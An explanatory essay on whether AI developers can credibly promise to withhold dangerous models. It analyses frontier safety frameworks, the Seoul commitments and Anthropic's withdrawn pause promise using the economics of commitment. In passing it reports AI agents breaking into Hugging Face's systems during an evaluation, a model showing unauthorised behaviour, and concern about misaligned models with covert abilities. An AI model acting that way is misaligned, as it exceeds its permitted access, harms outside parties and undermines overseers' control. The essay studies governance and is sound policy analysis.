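# Can AI developers credibly promise not to deploy risky systems?

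## What does a developer promise when it promises not to deploy?

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have published promises about what they will do if a system proves too dangerous to release. Anthropic and OpenAI made the first, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. The promises concern severe dangers, such as a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, or one that could break into well-defended computer networks on its own. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed a common text promising, in the extreme case, not to deploy such a system at all.

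Most of these promises are voluntary, and the companies that make them compete with one another, so it is fair to ask whether to believe them. A *commitment* is a statement that limits what its maker will do later. It is *credible* if, when the time comes, keeping it will be in the maker's interest or the maker will be unable to break it. Whether a promise not to deploy is credible depends a good deal on its wording.

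### What counts as deploying

Launching a new model is only one of at least five ways a developer can widen what an AI system reaches. Any such step is a *deployment extension*. OpenAI began to release a new model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, and said in *Path to Astra* that it was the company's first to meet the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in its own safety framework. A developer can also widen access to an existing model. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version until November, when it published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) so that anyone could run and alter it. A developer can give a model more tools or more autonomy. OpenAI's Codex, for example, lets a model work on the user's own computer, whereas a plain chatbot could only return text. A developer can weaken a model's safeguards, and OpenAI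 took a step in that direction when, as Fortune (2025) reported, it removed mass manipulation from the list of critical risks in its framework. Finally, a developer can put the same model to a new use. At OpenAI, a model that researchers have only trained and tested in isolation at some point becomes a tool for employees' practical work.

That last step is *internal deployment*, the developer's use of a system inside the company, whether or not the public can use it. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes three stages (research, internal deployment, external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next. A promise about public release alone would not cover the first two stages. This gap matters in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation, when no customer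 was using the agents.

### The marginal system

A developer considering an extension usually has systems on the market already. It has to decide on the *marginal system*, the next one it could deploy, judged by the benefit and risk it adds to what is already deployed. A model that can give dangerous advice about pathogens adds little risk if an equally able model has been free to download for a year, and perhaps a great deal if none exists. Similarly, a model slightly better than its predecessor adds only the benefit of the improvement, however useful the two may be together.

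The firm and the society around it will do this sum differently. The firm counts its own revenue and its own losses, while most of the harm from a disaster would fall on people who neither built the system nor bought it. Economists call harm of this kind an externality. Let π be the profit that the marginal system would bring, *u* what users gain beyond the price they pay, *p* the added probability of a disaster, *D* the total damage and *L* the most that the firm itself could lose. Deployment then pays for the firm when

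π > *p* × *L*

and for society when

π + *u* > *p* × *D*.

*L* cannot exceed what the firm is worth, so when *D* is large enough, a deployment can be worthwhile for the firm but not for society. Suppose a firm worth $500 billion can deploy a system that would earn it $400 million in profit and give users a further $300 million in benefits, but would add a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The firm's expected loss is $50 million, which leaves it $350 million ahead. Society's expected loss is $1 billion, which exceeds the combined benefits by $300 million. Damage on that scale has a precedent. Holden Karnofsky, in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that Covid-19 lowered economic output by $13.8 trillion against earlier forecasts.

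The gap can also run the other way. If *p* is tiny and *u* is large, a nervous firm might withhold a system that society would want deployed. π overstates the social benefit when part of π comes from customers taken from a rival.

Restraint reverses this imbalance, because the developer bears the competitive loss while everyone shares any safety benefit. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom, in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company has since described the pause as a competitive disadvantage, which it accepted without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

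Judging each extension only by the risk it adds can be misleading, because each extension becomes part of the baseline for the next. Ten steps that each add a tolerable risk can add up to a level that nobody would have accepted at the start. A threshold fixed in advance guards against some of this because it does not move with the baseline.

### The parts of a promise

Most promises not to deploy are what Karnofsky's primer calls *if-then commitments*. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development until they are. Karnofsky had worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Part of its appeal was political, because people who disagree about how soon a dangerous capability will arrive can still agree on what should happen when it does. Someone who thinks it will never arrive would expect the commitment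 to require little beyond testing.

A promise not to deploy has four elements. The *trigger* is the event that activates the promise, and the *action* is what the developer then does or refrains from doing. The *judge* is whoever decides whether the trigger and the action's conditions are satisfied. The *exit* is any term that lets the developer revise or suspend the promise.

> A developer might promise: "A named outside institute will test whether people without biological training can complete a laboratory exercise that stands in for making a pathogen, with our model as their only adviser. If more than one in ten succeed, we will give nobody outside the company access to the model until a red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weak points) has tried for eight weeks to extract such help and failed. The institute will also run the red-team test, and it will publish the results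 of both. We may suspend this promise 60 days after we announce that a rival has released a model with the same ability."

Each element can move by itself:

| Element | Weaker | Stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "If we conclude that the model poses a catastrophic risk" | The same one-in-ten rule on an easier exercise, so that the alarm comes early |
| Action | Add suitable safeguards and release | No outside access, no internal use, no further training |
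| Judge | The developer's own managers | A public authority that can stop the release |
| Exit | Suspension at once, for any reason | Suspension only after the outside institute confirms the rival's release |

A trigger is only as reliable as the tests used to detect it. Experiments with human novices are slow and expensive, so developers mostly rely on quicker tests that are easier than the dangerous task itself. For example, a model that does badly on questions about biology is unlikely to replace an expert adviser. Because these tests are easier, a developer can act when they suggest that the capability is near, before it is plainly there. The Carnegie Endowment primer calls this a buffer. Half-hearted testing undoes the benefit, because a model that looks harmless may do much better with other prompts, further training or more tools.

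The actions that developers promise to take vary a great deal. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe a December 2024 pledge by seventeen Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, to assess models for safety before making them public. The passage they quote does not commit the companies to withholding a model if the assessment goes badly. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework went further but gave the company an alternative to pausing. If safeguards were not ready in time, it would either put deployment or development on hold, or adopt additional protocols such as more precise early-warning tests. Karnofsky's worked example is stricter than both, because a developer that cannot meet the conditions should not deploy the model or even store it.

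A promise can also name a firm action but leave the standard for it vague. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in 2025, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework specifies no level of assurance and so "isn't much of a commitment". The objection seems right about the promised action, although the capability thresholds still fix the point at which the company must at least have an argument that the risks are sufficiently minimized.

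OpenAI judges its own safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, senior management approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Having several reviewers is better than having one, but all of them have reason to care about the company's revenue.

A developer that keeps its promise while a careless rival ignores the danger may lose ground without making anyone safer. The primer therefore suggests an escape clause for early voluntary commitments, which would free a developer if some actor outside the arrangement were close to building more capable models. OpenAI's own *exit clause*, announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, is narrower because it applies only if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Decoder reported that any adjustment also must not raise the overall level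 of risk. That condition concerns the risk OpenAI's system would add, which is small if the rival's system has already done the damage. But OpenAI estimates the added risk itself, at a time when it has a commercial reason to make the estimate low.

### The Seoul wording

The closest thing the industry has to a shared promise is the text that the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024. UK government publicity gave prominence to its strongest line, and the UK government has since added further companies to the original sixteen. In the copy held in an archive of AI policy texts, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The condition attached is that "mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds". Sorted by element, the text looks like this:

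| Element | What the companies undertook | What the text leaves to them |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | To set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" | Where the thresholds lie; home governments have input "as appropriate" |
| Action | To proceed only if remaining risks stay below the thresholds and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy at all | Which mitigations to try first, and for how long |
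| Judge | To go ahead "only if they assess" that the risks are low enough | The assessment itself; they must explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part |
| Exit | To publish any change of approach, with reasons | The change: their approaches "may evolve in the future" |

The promised action is stronger than in many company policies because it covers development as well as deployment. The other three elements weaken the promise. Each company draws its own line and decides for itself whether it has crossed it. A company can also depart from the commitment without pointing to a rival or an emergency, as long as it explains why publicly, and this exception covers even the paragraph that contains the promise not to develop or deploy. Only the broad outcome is fixed, which is that companies should "effectively identify, assess and manage risks".

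The text applies only to "frontier AI", which it defines as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced models. A company some distance behind the leaders could build a dangerous system outside that definition. The text also does not define "deploy". A company could read the word as covering only launches, or as also covering new tools or weaker safeguards, since the risk assessment must consider the context of deployment.

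The newest proposal from within the industry has a similar gap. According to a December 2026 account by InfoCom, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability. They favour perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next stretch of text, as a trigger alongside other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity values and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, which come from its internal code. Altman and Brockman leave open who would enforce the limits.

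### Promises, policies and decisions

Developers usually make such promises in a *frontier safety framework*, a published policy that sets out a developer's thresholds, safeguards and decision process for severe risks. Only the sentences in a framework that rule out some later conduct are commitments. Much of a framework instead describes who sits on which committee, how the tests work and what the company hopes to learn. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes thresholds as points that call for deeper inspection and, in some cases, heightened safeguards. A requirement to inspect a system does not by itself limit what the developer may do with it.

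A company can rewrite its own framework. OpenAI (2025) called its framework "a living document", and in August 2026 *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported a new revision, along with monitoring that adds about 20% in computing overhead. That revision appears to tighten the rules, whereas Anthropic's revision earlier that year withdrew a promise to pause. A framework can also be legally binding. Since January 2026, a California statute has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it. OpenAI now covers its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and continues to revise its Preparedness Framework as a statement of its own approach.

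A decision to delay a particular model is different from a promise made in advance. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to the model it had released that month. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the version "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. In the remarks NPR carried, Jain did not tie the delay to a published threshold. The delay is evidence that OpenAI will sometimes hold a model back, but it gives a rival or a regulator little basis for predicting the next case. With GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, the framework already contained a "Critical" level, and stronger safeguards had to follow once OpenAI announced that the model had reached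 it.

A decision can include a promise. When OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in the week before the delay, it added that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This is a commitment because it limits what OpenAI may do later, although the condition is OpenAI's own confidence and OpenAI judges whether it has been met.

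## Why is a promise to hold back hard to believe?

Before a dangerous model exists, its developer can promise not to deploy it. The developer has to keep that promise once the model is finished, when it has already paid for the training and customers are waiting. Even a sincere promise can fail at that point, because the developer's interests may have changed. Economists have studied the same problem in governments, bargainers and manufacturers since the 1950s, and their work makes it possible to say fairly precisely when a promise will hold.

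### Plans that stop being optimal

Suppose a government wants to keep houses off a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for dams or levees there. If people believed this, nobody would build. But they can see that once the houses are there, the government's best choice will be to protect them, so they build and the government pays. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) uses this example to explain *time inconsistency*, which means that a plan that is best when it is made may no longer be best when the time comes to carry it out. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, society would gain from letting everyone copy it, but inventors who expected this would invent less.

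The mathematics shows what goes missing. Take two periods. Let *S* be the benefit to society, *x*₁ and *x*₂ what people do in each period, and *a*₂ the government's policy in the second. People act on what they expect, so *a*₂ influences *x*₁ even though it comes later. A government that settles *a*₂ in advance therefore takes account of the following term:

(∂*x*₁/∂*a*₂) × (∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + ∂*S*/∂*x*₂ × ∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁)

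The first bracket is how much the expected policy changes what people do beforehand. The second is the value of that earlier behaviour, both directly and through its effect on later behaviour. A government that waits until the second period leaves out the whole term, because *x*₁ has already happened. The two governments choose the same policy only if one of the brackets is zero.

For an AI developer, *x*₁ is whatever other people do because they believe the promise. For example, a safety researcher might take a job at the company, a large customer might sign a long contract, or a legislature might put off passing a law. The developer has already received these benefits by launch day, and holding back will not earn them again. Its reason for keeping the promise has to come from what happens afterwards.

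Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments should follow rules and give up *discretion*, the freedom to choose whatever looks best at the time. They preferred simple rules, so that anyone could see when a government departed from them, and suggested that the rules should change slowly except in emergencies. In one version, Congress would pass rules for taxes and the money supply that took effect only two years later. If a safety framework has vague thresholds and the developer can revise it overnight, departures are hard to see and changes aren't delayed. Two years would be a long time in AI, where OpenAI had a successor to GPT-6 Astra nearly ready within a month of Astra's release. A shorter notice period could still work if it lasted longer than the advantage of launching immediately.

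Unlike most promises, a promise to withhold a model must also be kept indefinitely. The developer can release the model on any later day, and it cannot recall the weights once it has published them. *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) treats credibility as a matter of degree, measured by a constant probability that a central bank will go back on its plan. On the same approach, a developer with a 5% chance of releasing the model each month has only a 54% chance of withholding it for a year. In practice the monthly chance would not be constant, because it would jump when a rival launched something.

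### Giving up the freedom to choose

One solution is to attach a penalty to breaking the promise. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and a seller who knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $16,001 would now cost him $21,001, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Giving up the option to pay more helps the buyer because the bet really has changed his incentives and the seller can see that it has.

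A buyer can use a commitment to get a better price, but people also need commitments to be trusted. Schelling points out that the legal "right" to be sued is useful to a company because nobody would otherwise lend to it or sign a contract with it. A voluntary promise to the public usually gives nobody a contract to enforce. Even a right to sue is limited by what the defendant can pay. Schelling gives the example of a contractor without the assets to pay damages, and an AI company facing a claim for trillions of dollars would be in much the same position.

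Reputation can enforce a promise in place of a court if outsiders can observe both the promise and whether the developer keeps it. When they cannot observe the conduct that matters, Schelling suggests tying the bargain to something they can observe. For example, employers pay salesmen by sales because they cannot measure effort. Similarly, a developer could promise to publish an external test report before any employee beyond the research team uses a new model, since outsiders can notice a missing report much more easily than an inadequate safeguard.

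Schelling also warns against commitments that leave room for judgment. He was writing about threats, but the same reasoning applies to promises. People who see a loophole in a promise will expect its maker to use it. OpenAI's "sufficiently minimized" standard is open to this objection. The house buyer's bet has a different weakness, because the seller might pay the third party to cancel it. The person who can release someone from a commitment should therefore be hard to reach or have good reason to refuse. If a developer needs only its own board's permission to drop a promise, it can get that permission at the next board meeting.

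Trust can also grow in steps. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to charity if the other does, each may be tempted to let the other pay first and then keep their own money. If they split their gifts into many small payments, each can test the other while risking little. A developer might likewise build a record by meeting deadlines for test reports before it asks anyone to rely on a promise to withhold a valuable model. Such a record is useful but limited evidence, since a company that keeps its promises when little is at stake may still break one when it has much more to lose.

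### What a reputation is worth

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, studied when a manufacturer will keep a promise about quality that buyers cannot check before paying. The manufacturer can cheat by making a cheap version and selling it at the full price. Klein and Leffler assume that every buyer hears of this by the next period and never buys such a product from the firm again. Even so, the firm will cheat if the honest price only just covers its costs, because it has no future profit to lose. It will stay honest only if it earns a premium on honest sales and the present value of that premium exceeds the one-time gain from cheating.

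For an AI developer, let *G* be the one-time gain from deploying a system that it promised to withhold. Let *R* be the yearly premium from being trusted, which might come from customers who pay more, staff who accept lower salaries or regulators who interfere less. If outsiders notice a breach, the developer loses the premium from the following year onwards. With a discount factor *d* (the value today of a dollar next year), its reputation is worth

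*V* = *Rd* + *Rd*² + *Rd*³ + … = *R* × *d* / (1 − *d*).

Outsiders may fail to notice. If they notice with probability *q*, the developer expects a breach to cost it *q* × *V*, so it keeps its word when

*G* ≤ *q* × *V*.

This is the simplest form of the keeping condition. Suppose trust brings in $500 million a year and *d* is 0.9, so the reputation is worth $4.5 billion. If deploying would earn the developer $2 billion, it keeps the promise as long as *q* is at least 2/4.5, or about 0.44.

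Now suppose that a rival launches a similar model and the developer's customers begin to leave. Counting the customers it would save, deploying is now worth $6 billion. The promise fails even if everyone is certain to notice, because the gain exceeds the entire value of the reputation. Other changes can have a similar effect:

| Case | *G* ($bn) | *V* ($bn) | Lowest *q* at which the developer keeps its word |
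|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 | 4.5 | 0.44 |
| A rival's launch raises the gain | 6 | 4.5 | None |
| Trust brings in half as much per year | 2 | 2.25 | 0.89 |
| The discount factor falls to 0.8 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| The premium lasts only three years | 2 | 1.2 | None |

The last two rows matter for a young industry. The discount factor reflects both interest and the chance that the company survives to collect the premium. A developer that expects one firm to win most of the market within three years has little reason to protect its reputation for the years after that. It may also expect customers to forget a broken promise.

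The value of *R* is also uncertain because customers may not want to punish a developer that breaks its promise. In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers punish a dishonest manufacturer because they received a bad product. Someone who buys access to an AI model that its developer promised to withhold probably gets a better product than before, while most of the danger falls on other people. The premium therefore has to come from people who value the promise itself, and if there are few of them, detecting every broken promise will not help.

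Detection is also difficult because outsiders can see that a company has launched a model but may be unable to tell whether the launch broke a promise, especially if the company judges its own safeguards. *q* is therefore the chance that outsiders recognise a breach, and vague wording lowers it even when the launch is public. Klein and Leffler note that a firm needs a larger premium to stay honest where buyers communicate poorly or forget.

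The developer has a further reason to hold back, which is that it might suffer in a disaster itself. With *p* again as the added probability of a disaster and *L* as the most that the firm could lose, the condition becomes

*G* ≤ *q* × *V* + *p* × *L*.

That is only $50 million for the $500 billion firm in the earlier example, where the added risk is 1 in 10,000. It lowers the required *q* in the starting case from 0.44 to 0.43. If the risk were 1 in 100, the term would be $5 billion, and the firm would withhold a $2 billion system even without a promise.

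The promise matters most between these extremes. If the gain is again $6 billion and outsiders are certain to recognise a breach, the developer keeps its word only if *p* is at least 0.3%. But if a disaster would cost $10 trillion, society loses from the deployment once *p* passes 0.06%, even if the full $6 billion counts as a social benefit. This ignores any further gain to users. Between 0.06% and 0.3%, the developer does better by breaking a promise that society would want it to keep. The range is probably somewhat wider, because adding the two losses counts some of the same money twice, since a firm bankrupted by a disaster has no reputation left to lose. The developer also relies on its own estimate of *p*, which may be too low if the people who designed the safeguards overrate them.

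### Adding something to lose

A developer whose reputation is worth too little can pledge something else. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, wrote about business partners who use *hostages*, meaning assets that one side forfeits if it breaks its word. He observed that credible commitments mostly appear alongside irreversible, specialised investments. If the developer pledges a hostage worth *H*, the condition becomes

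*G* ≤ *q* × (*V* + *H*) + *p* × *L*.

If we ignore the small disaster term, a $1.5 billion pledge is enough to keep a developer to its promise despite the $6 billion gain from breaking it, provided outsiders are certain to recognise a breach. If they have only a 50% chance of recognising one, the pledge must be $7.5 billion. Better monitoring can therefore greatly reduce the amount a developer needs to pledge.

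Some investments make a firm's promise more believable, even if the firm didn't make them for that purpose, because they would lose their value if it broke the promise and its customers left. Klein and Leffler point to spending that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the business, such as advertising for its own brand. A data centre provides less assurance, because a developer that lost its customers could rent the machines to a competitor.

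A good hostage is valuable to the side that gives it but nearly worthless to the side that holds it, so the holder has little reason to claim a false breach. The holder must also be willing to enforce the forfeit after a real breach, when the model is already out and punishment cannot bring it back. A government that has vowed not to protect houses on a flood plain faces the same problem once the houses are built. A bond posted by an AI developer would have to solve both problems, perhaps by having an independent body decide whether a breach occurred and by making the forfeit automatic.

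### When the threshold is wrong

Even if a developer could make its promise unbreakable, doing so might be unwise, because the threshold could be wrong. A test might overstate what a model can do, or a new safeguard that nobody foresaw might remove the danger. Suppose one alarm in five is false, and each false alarm keeps a harmless system worth $3 billion off the market. An unbreakable promise is then worthwhile only if the other four alarms prevent, on average, at least $750 million of net harm each.

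Governments that fix an exchange rate must also decide how strongly to commit. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, argue that a stronger commitment is more damaging to abandon, and that this is a key reason policymakers hold back from strong commitments. A developer could be reluctant to bind itself for the same reason, so its reluctance is not proof of bad faith.

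The usual compromise is to penalize breaking a promise without making it impossible. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, restates her 1992 model, in which a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. The government can dismiss the banker, but only by hurting itself politically. In ordinary times, dismissal isn't worth the political damage. It would be in an extreme crisis, and the banker, knowing this, gives way just far enough to keep the job. The government gets low inflation most of the time and a flexible response in a crisis, without ever dismissing anyone.

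A developer's reputation already works as an exit price of this kind. If breaking its promise would cost it $4.5 billion in reputation, the developer will keep the promise when the gain from breaking it is $2 billion and break it when the gain is $6 billion. In Lohmann's model of a central bank, the pressure to depart from the commitment is strongest in a severe crisis, which is also when departing does the most good. An AI developer, however, faces the most pressure when a rival has launched, and that launch is no evidence that the threshold was wrong. The launch may reduce the risk that the developer's own system adds, or deploying that system may give the world two dangerous systems instead of one. A high exit price can deter a developer from breaking its promise for a small gain, but someone still has to examine its reason for breaking it.

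Lohmann's account of *audience costs*, the penalties that onlookers impose on someone who breaks a commitment, helps to explain who might punish a broken promise. She contrasts a couple who discuss marriage in a restaurant with a couple who say their vows in church, where an audience knows exactly what each has promised. Among a government's audiences, voters can remove it but pay little attention to excuses, while specialists understand the excuses but have less power. Germany's central bank regularly missed its money supply target but kept its reputation, because it explained each miss to specialists who could judge whether the reason was good.

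AI safety researchers may be able to tell a sensible revision of a promise from a convenient one, but they cannot persuade many customers to leave a company that breaks its word. The public could do a company more damage but might see any revision as a broken promise. An exit clause written in advance can help both groups by stating which departures from the promise they should excuse.

The developer can also misuse the clause by invoking it when it doesn't apply. Suppose that outsiders would recognise a breach with probability 0.8. In the starting case, the expected penalty is $3.6 billion, which exceeds the $2 billion gain. If the developer can pass off half of its unjustified departures as justified, the effective probability falls to 0.4 and the expected penalty to $1.8 billion, which is less than the gain, so the promise is no longer credible. Much therefore depends on whether the developer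 alone decides when the clause applies, as OpenAI does under its own clause.

Another danger of exit clauses is that expecting an exit can cause one, as with fixed exchange rates. If investors expect a government to use its exit clause, they sell the currency, which can force the government to use the clause. A peg with an exit clause can therefore be worse than a peg without one. Similarly, AI developers that expect each other to leave an agreement might prepare launches that give everyone grounds for leaving.

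### Motives other than money

The keeping condition treats a developer as a business that seeks profit. Klein and Leffler explicitly assume that managers put no value on honesty for its own sake. Yet some founders and employees of AI companies may care more about preventing a disaster, or about keeping their word, than about profit. Let *M* be the amount that the people in charge would give up for such reasons. It goes on the same side of the condition as the reputation. In the case of the $6 billion gain with certain detection, an *M* of $1.5 billion would be enough for them to keep a promise that a purely commercial firm would break, so the objection has some force.

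Good motives do not remove time inconsistency, though. The flood-plain government builds the levees because it wants only what is best for its citizens. Kydland and Prescott write that policymakers should follow rules even though they are not "stupid or evil". Lohmann makes the same point about a benevolent dictator, and Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that the result holds even in a society whose members all have the same tastes.

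A founder who fears a disaster could reason in a similar way. If a careless rival is about to take the lead, the founder may conclude that their own, more careful company must deploy to stay ahead. Concern for safety then becomes another reason to break the promise, and the founder can do so with a clear conscience. Outsiders who understand this will doubt the promise from the start.

Outsiders also have trouble telling which founders are sincere, because all of them benefit from appearing so. Schelling discusses someone who pretends to want revenge so badly that he would carry out a ruinous threat, and remarks that truly vengeful people can probably do this best. Sincere founders can prove themselves better by pledging a large hostage. If they are sure they will keep the promise, they can do so with little expected loss, whereas a founder who plans to cheat would expect to lose the hostage.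 A refusal to pledge anything is harder to interpret, because even a sincere founder might refuse for fear that the threshold is wrong. Founders also leave eventually, so a company's promise may have to survive a new chief executive or a board that answers to different investors.

Employees with strong convictions may make a promise more believable than founders do. Schelling describes union leaders who stir up their members before a wage negotiation, so that the leaders would lose their positions if they settled for less than they demanded. A developer that uses its promise to recruit people puts itself in a similar position. Some of them may resign if the developer breaks the promise, so a breach would harm the developer more. They may also learn of an internal deployment that no outsider could see, so a breach is more likely to be detected. This protection is weaker if the employees come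 to share the founder's view that the company has to stay ahead.

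## Why did Anthropic withdraw its promise to pause?

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy in which it had promised not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The new version contains no such general promise. Anthropic's main argument was that a company that pauses alone may fall behind without making anyone safer. The withdrawal also matters for other companies' promises, because Anthropic had published the first frontier safety framework and many of the companies that followed had modelled theirs on it.

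### The promise and its exits

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023 sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. A more capable model needed a higher level, with stronger protection against misuse and against theft of its weights. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time. The promise survived several revisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risks acceptable.

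Anthropic's promise had an exit clause for dangerous rivals. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund trace how the clause changed between versions of the policy. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, in October 2024, had a much broader clause in a footnote. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In that case Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate.

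Anthropic could also amend the policy. Its board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, and nobody outside the company has to agree. Under the current rules, the company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice.

Anthropic had used this power to change its policy before 2026. Version 2.0 replaced tests fixed in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from a threshold, and it doubled the interval between full assessments to six months. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. Two months later, it activated the third level, ASL-3, for the first time and narrowed that level's security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the danger at this level came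 mainly from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that few employees could affect this danger by stealing a model. That may well be right, but Anthropic changed the standard just as it had to meet it.

In its own history of the policy, Anthropic also admits that it finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. These admissions are some evidence of good faith, though the failures were small and admitting them did the company little harm.

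### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the stricter requirements moved into the second group, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate safeguards | Pause development and deployment | Delay only in certain situations, which depend on rivals |
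| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | ASL-3 protections, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by states | Required at a higher level | Recommended to the industry |
| AI that automates AI research | A documented case that Anthropic has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | The same kind of argument, recommended to the industry |
| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

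Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place, but it dropped radiological and nuclear risks from its list. Williams and Freund note that it gave no reason.

An appendix sets out when Anthropic would still delay. The commitments cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. It also promises to make a significant effort to copy any better safeguard that a competitor has introduced at similar cost, but does not commit to delaying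 for it.

These commitments do not cover the situation Anthropic says it fears most, in which a close competitor has a similar model and poor safeguards. In that case, the company may go ahead, reasoning that its system adds little to the danger. It must publish what it knows about its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe its efforts to get governments to act. The board and the trust must both approve the report.

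The new version also changes what happens when Anthropic is unsure about its rivals. Under the old exit clause, Anthropic could drop its promise to pause only if it had grounds for thinking that a rival had passed a threshold or soon would. Now it has a duty to delay only if it has clear evidence that no rival is close, or strong evidence that all of them are careful. Companies guard information about unreleased models, so Anthropic will often lack evidence either way, in which case the old policy required a pause and the new one allows it to proceed.

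In exchange, outsiders get more information. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why the benefits justify it. The August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, breaks its argument about misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developer did not intend) into eight claims. One limitation it lists is that the models might have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes. Anthropic must also admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's contribution looks small next to that of rivals' models.

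The Roadmap contains public goals for safety work, which Anthropic says are not "hard commitments". Anthropic has met some of them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 it finished an automated system for finding ways round its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months before the target date. It had expressed only moderate confidence in reaching that goal, so the result is some evidence that it follows through. But Anthropic chose the goals to be achievable, and missing one would not stop a launch.

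### The revisions since February

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July. Version 3.1 stated explicitly that the company remained free to pause in cases the appendix did not cover. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. This gives outsiders some indication of the company's attitude but does not rule out any course of action.

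Other changes affected who can check the company. The trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewer. But Anthropic now has to show the complete report to only 200 employees, while other employees see a version with minimal redactions. It had previously promised the complete report to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic cited secrecy and its own growth, but the change means fewer people can notice if the published version leaves out something important.

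The threshold for automated AI research changed most often. Before 2026, it was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Version 3.0 changed it to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Later versions explained how to calculate this. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold (3 × 3). Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the pace of progress has doubled when one year brings that much. Version 3.4 added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes, because progress might then continue at the same rate.

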